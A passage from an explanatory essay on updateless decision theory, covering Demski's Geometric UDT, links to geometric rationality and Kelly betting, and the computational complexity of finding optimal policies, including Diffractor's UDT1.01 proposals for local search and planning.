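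Demski suggests reducing this dependence on grouping by weighting each hypothesis by its probability. One way is to raise each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability before multiplying. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves, each with half the probability, then leaves the product unchanged. But heads and tails are not identical, so it still matters whether we separate them.

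Weighting by probability can make the lizards almost harmless. For illustration, suppose the gain on Earth is proportional to *q*, the share of Omega's requests that the agent accepts, while the lizards' reward is proportional to the share it refuses. If Lizard World has probability *ε* and the baseline is zero for both, the agent maximizes

*q*^(1 − *ε*) × (1 − *q*)^*ε*

and the best *q* is 1 − *ε*. An agent that gives Lizard World one chance in a million refuses one request in a million. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because doubling it multiplies the product by the same factor, 2^*ε*, for every policy. Demski had hoped that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring such worlds on the grounds that they are "too greedy".

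But the baseline in *Geometric UDT* is what an updateful agent would achieve, and an updateful agent refuses Omega every time, which the lizards reward. Any payment would leave the Lizard World hypothesis below its baseline, so the agent has to keep refusing, however improbable the lizards are, unless it can offer them something else.

Demski acknowledges a related weakness when two sets of values are exact opposites. No policy can benefit both, and any policy that harms neither gives both a gain of zero. This makes the whole product zero, so the agent has no reason to choose an improvement for everyone else. If every set of values has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the baseline without harming some hypothesis. He expects this to happen often with machine learning, and suggests that the agent might need agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that is very likely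 to include human values. Another commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the agent also has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below its baseline before it compares products.

### The connection with geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant 2022) groups Nash bargaining with other techniques that tend to maximize a *geometric expectation*. This is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability (Garrabrant, *The Geometric Expectation*). For a fair coin, it is the square root of the product of the two values. In the weekly illustration, the geometric expectation is $100 for never paying Omega, zero for always paying, and $505 for paying in 49.5 percent of weeks.

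Kelly betting, another technique in the group, maximizes the geometric expectation of a gambler's wealth. Offered odds of 100 to 1 on a fair coin, a Kelly bettor stakes 49.5 percent of his money. This is the same fraction of income that the agent pays Omega on tails, so the result doesn't require a negotiation. An ordinary updateless agent with the original prior will also choose 49.5 percent if its utility is the logarithm of its average weekly total, which makes each extra dollar matter less the more it has. Bargaining gives a different answer from ordinary UDT here only because the illustration treats dollars as utility.

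Readers of *The Geometric Expectation* noticed that the method depends on where we put zero. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the highest ordinary expectation, but it can change which has the highest geometric expectation. One reader suggested counting the gambler's whole bank balance instead of what each bet adds to it. Utility has no such natural zero, so a bargain between hypotheses needs another baseline.

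Demski calls the link between *Geometric UDT* and Garrabrant's ideas a bit weak. His agent maximizes expected utility under its fair prior, so it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for choosing by expected utility, while geometric rationality does not. He had earlier wondered whether an agent should use geometric expectations for the uncertainties it ought to update on and ordinary ones for the rest. An AI that used geometric expectations for its uncertainty about puppies and rainbows, and ordinary ones for Omega's coin, could learn what it values and still pay Omega on tails. It would still need a way to tell which kind of expectation to use for each uncertainty.

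## The cost of computing a policy over all observation histories

Delays, bargains and restricted priors change how an agent scores its policies, but it still has to find the policy with the highest score. The examples so far had only a handful of policies to compare, but the number becomes enormous once the agent makes more than a few observations.

### Counting the policies

Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent makes one of two observations and then chooses one of two acts. There are two possible observation histories at the first step, four at the second and 1,024 at the tenth, or 2,046 altogether. A policy prescribes one of two acts for each, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies. Each further step roughly squares the number of policies:

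| Steps | Histories | Policies | Decision points when working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 42 |
| 10 | 2,046 | A number with 616 digits | 699,050 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | A number with 631,306 digits | About 733 billion |

In a separable problem, the agent can work backwards through decision points instead of going through every policy. Each decision point is defined by what the agent has observed and done so far. At every decision point in the tenth step, the agent finds the better act under the posterior and records its expected value. It then uses those values as the payoffs for the ninth step, and so on back to the first. It solves each continuation only once, however many policies contain it.

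An agent that updates can skip much of this work too. If it waits for its first observation before planning, it has to plan for only the 349,525 decision points consistent with what it saw. After its first act and second observation, 87,381 remain. Using a posterior that summarizes the history reduces the work further. If the agent guesses the urn after each of ten draws, and its guesses don't affect the draws, it has to consider only 65 combinations of step and number of red balls.

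### When prescriptions interact

With cross-branch dependence, the agent can no longer discard the branches it has ruled out, because its act may affect what happens there. Some of these problems are still easy. If the effects of the prescriptions simply add up, we can write

EU(*π*) = constant + Σ over histories *h* of V(*h*, *π*(*h*))

where V(*h*, *a*) is the total effect of prescribing act *a* at history *h*, counted across all branches and weighted by the prior. In Omega's game, V is −50 + 5,000 for paying on tails and zero for refusing. The agent can't calculate V from its posterior, but it can still choose the act for each history separately.

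The search becomes hard when the effect of one prescription depends on another. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a sequence of posts on adapting UDT to limited computing power, treats this dependence as the main obstacle. If Omega considers what the agent would do in four situations, with two acts available in each, it can attach any payoff to each of the 16 combinations. A separable problem would need only eight numbers, one for each act in each situation. The ten-step problem needs 4,092 numbers if it is separable, but can need one for every policy if it is not.

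The opening post of *UDT1.01* describes the worst case, in which an environment rewards one exact policy and punishes all others. If the agent can find out a policy's score only by calculating it, the score of a policy with 2,045 of its 2,046 prescriptions right doesn't show that the policy is close to the rewarded one.

Diffractor also asks where the agent gets all these numbers. Someone has to put a huge amount of information about the environment into the prior before a UDT agent can choose, even though the agent seems to choose before it has learned anything.

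### How hard the problem is in theory

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the problem's description. *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of that length. *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *PSPACE* contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. *NEXP* contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution may itself be exponentially long. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, and *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but P is known to differ from NEXP.

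In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied an agent that acts step by step in a world where the next state depends on the current state, the agent's act, and chance. If the agent can always see the state, finding the best policy is P-complete. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. If it sees nothing, a policy is a fixed sequence of acts, and the problem is NP-complete.

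These problems are separable, so updateful and updateless agents want the same policy, but finding it can be hard for both. An agent that updates doesn't have to list every possible policy, but it may still have to consider a different posterior for each history.

Preparing in advance may not help much either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that under partial observation there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best policy, even after unlimited preparation. McAllister remarked that an algorithm that remembers its best mapping never has to calculate expected utility again, but the policy may also be too long to store. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* shows that some problems with short descriptions have policies that need more than polynomial space, unless a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is false.

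None of this involves cross-branch dependence. The closest well-studied equivalent of such dependence is a team whose members make separate observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general. Any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

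The proof uses a puzzle about tiles. The environment picks two squares at random on a large grid. Each agent learns the position of one square, bit by bit, and chooses a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same but the tiles differ, if a tile in the top left corner is the wrong type, or if tiles on adjacent squares don't match. The agents can be certain of losing nothing only if their policies describe a valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid with 1,024 squares to a side, each agent observes 20 bits, but its policy has to cover more than a million squares.

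We can turn this into a problem for one updateless agent by replacing the second agent with a predictor. The predictor works out which tile the agent would have chosen if it had seen a different square, then compares the two tiles. Again, the agent is safe only if its policy tiles the grid. So if a problem may contain predictors that compare what the agent would do after different histories, finding the best policy is at least as hard as the tile puzzle. Some problems with predictors are still easy, such as Omega's original offer, which requires comparing only two policies.

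*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a shared belief state. If team members can make all their observations public, they face an ordinary planning problem again. But an agent in one branch can't tell its counterpart in another branch what it has seen, so the two share only the prior and whatever they can both calculate from it.

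Similar difficulties arise when a single player forgets. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1992 result by Koller and Megiddo that a player who never forgets can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree itself grows exponentially with the number of steps. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard even when the input is the whole tree.

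Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the policy with the highest expected utility is NP-hard even when the tree is only three moves deep and all the player's decision points look the same to her. Her expected utility then contains products of her own probabilities. For example, if she stops with probability *p* at each decision point, the chance that she continues twice and then stops is (1 − *p*)² × *p*. Maximizing such expressions is hard in general, and even approximating the maximum as closely as we like probably takes too much computation.

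This matters for updateless agents because a predictor may simulate them. As Tewolde and colleagues note, an agent may act both in a simulation and in the real world, and the real agent won't know what the simulated one saw. We can treat the two as one player who has forgotten what it saw in the simulation, but that player then needs a single strategy that works in both places.

### Ways to search less

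Dai's original theory, UDT1, reduces computation by choosing an act only for the history that has occurred. In the ten-step problem, the agent compares two acts instead of 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies. If the effects of acts after different histories add up, the agent finds the act that the best policy prescribes. If those effects interact, it has to guess what it would do after other histories, and it can choose the wrong act, as Dai's numbered copies did.

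Diffractor is willing to accept this risk. The agent would start from a guess about its own policy and keep making small improvements. One of the sequence's examples is a game in which the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. It loses the fight and gets nothing if the monster is prepared, and the probability of this equals the probability *p* that the agent chooses to fight. Its expected utility is

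*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²

Fighting slightly more often helps if *p* is below one quarter and hurts if it is above, so the improvements stop at one quarter, where the agent expects 9/16, the best it can do. In a problem with thousands of histories, small improvements may lead to a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Diffractor expects the result to be pretty good in practice, but the example of the policy that misses a perverse environment's demand by a single prescription shows that this is not guaranteed.

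Finding a stable policy can also take a lot of computation. Tewolde and colleagues consider strategies that a forgetful player has no reason to change at any one group of decision points she can't tell apart. If she assumes that a change would apply to the whole group, finding such a strategy is NP-hard. If she assumes that it would apply only to her present decision, the problem is complete for *CLS*, a class of problems that involve making small improvements until none remain. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that solves every problem in CLS.

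The agent could look for groups of histories that don't influence each other instead of settling for a local improvement. If the 2,046 histories formed 1,023 separate pairs, it could try the four combinations in each pair, for a total of 4,092 comparisons. Independence also makes some team problems easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify problems between P and NEXP in difficulty, including cases where one agent's acts don't affect what happens to another or what it observes, and give polynomial-time algorithms for some of them.

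But a few links per history can be enough to connect all the histories. Each square in the tile puzzle has at most four neighbours, yet a choice in one corner can restrict the choices in the opposite corner through a long chain of squares.

Diffractor's *influence measure* distinguishes strong links from weak ones by how much switching the act at one history changes the probabilities of what the agent observes after another. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, the influence is 0.03, and the affected history has a prior probability of 0.001. Switching the act can then change expected utility through that link by at most about 0.00003. An agent could ignore a hundred such links and lose no more than about 0.003 in expected utility.

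The agent can't ignore every branch with a low prior probability, because its own history may be just as improbable. After 25 fair coin flips, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in 33 million. A Lizard World with a prior probability of one in a million can therefore outweigh the agent's own branch, even if utilities are bounded. Limiting the total influence of all the agent's decisions on any one event would help more. Diffractor finds that such a limit follows if each prescription's effect on the probabilities of observations never depends on the rest of the policy. A world that requires exact obedience after every history would break the limit. If the limit holds, the agent expects to defer to any one early concern only about once, although it might still defer repeatedly along a very improbable history.

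The same assumption makes environments much shorter to describe. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent needs about |A| × |O|²ⁿ numbers, or about two million in our example, where |A| is the number of acts, |O| the number of observations and *n* the number of steps. If it tracks only how each later act affects its present expected utility, it needs about |A| × |O|ⁿ, or roughly 2,000. This is like knowing that keeping secrets is generally useful without working out every situation in which it is. The number still grows exponentially with *n*. Sorting similar histories into far fewer bins could make the growth polynomial, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to choose the bins.

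The agent can also search only a restricted class of policies. If prescriptions may depend only on the latest observation, there are four policies, however many steps there are. If they may also depend on the step, ten steps allow about a million. The agent still compares whole policies, so it can coordinate across branches, but the best policy may be outside the class. The search can also remain hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with short descriptions under partial observation. Finding the best one is NP^PP-complete, which roughly means guessing a policy and then solving a hard counting problem to check its score. Without the restriction, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

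### Planning for what one will come to know

These methods assume that the agent can say in advance what it might observe and how each response would turn out. A limited agent has to calculate these things, and the results are also new information.

Diffractor therefore distinguishes *plannable* observations from *unplanned* ones. The colour of a ball is plannable, because the agent can write a policy entry for each colour before the draw. The agent might also calculate that always following the majority colour scores 27/32. It would have acted differently if the result had been much lower, so the result works like an observation. But its policy has no entry for that result, because it did the calculation to choose the policy. It could add an entry for every possible result, but filling them in would require further calculations, which would produce more unplanned results.

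Demski's dialogue describes this as a *size problem*. For an agent to consider all the ways its beliefs might turn out, its later beliefs have to "fit inside" its present ones. They may not fit if they are at least as detailed. For example, a 40-bit memory has about a trillion possible states, so an agent with that much memory couldn't store a table giving the probability of each state for a later agent with the same amount.

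A short program could replace the table, since a few lines of code can define probabilities for a trillion cases, but the agent has to run the program to use it. If the agent's later self will have thought for a year, predicting its beliefs in detail may take a year of thought. In that case the agent can either do the thinking now, which defeats the purpose of planning beforehand, or make a rough guess and risk committing itself to a bad policy.

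The agent can also leave some entries in its policy blank and fill each one in when it reaches that observation history. Waiting often helps because the agent can base a later choice on more information, as when it draws a ball before naming an urn. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* extends this argument from observations to calculations but identifies two exceptions. The first is when an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't predict what the agent would choose later. The second is when the agent has reason to expect that its later estimates will be wrong.

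When the agent does fill in a blank, it has to decide whose beliefs to use. Diffractor's answer depends on what the act affects:

| What the act affects | Beliefs to use |
|---|---|
| The agent's own future | Its present beliefs |
| Something that has already happened, through a prediction | Those of the past self that expected the present act to affect it |
| Another branch | Those of the latest past self that didn't know which branch it would be in |

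For Omega's coin, this means the agent uses the beliefs it held just before the toss, which reflect everything it had learned about Omega and the coin by then. It therefore pays, and unlike an agent that updates after ten weeks, it doesn't stop paying just because time has passed. It can still refuse if the direct cost of paying turns out to be far higher than its past self expected.

This seems a sensible way to avoid relying on the agent's first beliefs, but it doesn't remove every old mistake. The latest self that didn't know whether it was on Earth or in Lizard World might be the one from before the agent had observed anything. Diffractor's method also corrects for cases where a past self expected its later self to judge badly. The argument that no alternative improves on the method needs strong assumptions, and Diffractor couldn't get it to work with a logical inductor supplying the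 beliefs. According to the sequence's page, the eighth of ten posts will give an algorithm, but the page lists only the first five.

### Whether there is an ideal to approximate

Updating can be read as an approximation to UDT that is easier to compute. The imaginary Bayesian in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests this. Switching to new beliefs can take less computation than treating them as an observation and working out how every possible policy would respond. On this reading, an agent with unlimited computing power would choose a complete policy, and other agents would update to save computation.

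Viewing updating as an approximation to computing a full policy works well for separable problems, where updating gives exactly the right act for much less work. It doesn't explain why an updateful agent refuses to pay Omega. Comparing the two policies in that problem takes almost no computing power, and the agent refuses however much it has. We would expect an approximation to improve with more resources, at least on a problem this small. A local search that keeps the prior's weights is a better candidate for an approximation, since it pays Omega and loses accuracy only where the acts prescribed for different observations interact.

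Even in separable problems, an agent can't assume that a fast method will find a policy close to the best. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that for several kinds of planning under partial observation, polynomial-time algorithms cannot, or probably cannot, guarantee a policy within a constant factor or constant amount of the best. A fast method may still do well on the problems an agent actually meets, but the agent needs evidence about those problems to expect this, and the existence of an ideal policy isn't such evidence.

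Demski resists treating UDT as the perfect standard, and he illustrates why with an AI that has two candidates for the human prior. More computation would help the AI optimize for an even mixture of the two, but it wouldn't make the mixture the right thing to optimize for.

The size problem also raises doubt about whether the ideal policy is well defined. A policy has a prior expected utility only if the prior assigns probabilities to the things the policy responds to. Suppose an agent has never considered a certain calculation, and Omega then uses its result in place of a coin flip. If we extend the agent's prior by giving the winning result a probability of one half, the best policy is to pay. If we give it a probability of 1 in 200, the best policy is to refuse. The agent's actual beliefs don't determine which probability to use.

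Filling such gaps with whatever the agent would believe if it had unlimited computing power doesn't give us the policy that a limited agent should try to approximate. With unlimited computing power, the agent would already know the result, and would see no reason to pay when the result was the losing one. A limited agent that copied this behaviour would refuse whenever it found a losing result, and so would forgo the prizes that Omega pays on winning ones.

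The approximation reading is more convincing for problems that an agent can describe completely, such as Omega's coin or a small tile puzzle, because the prior determines a best policy even if the agent can't compute it. The second reading seems more accurate when the policy must cover everything an agent might learn or work out over its whole existence. In that case, the agent needs some way to decide which beliefs should define "best" before it can approximate a best policy.
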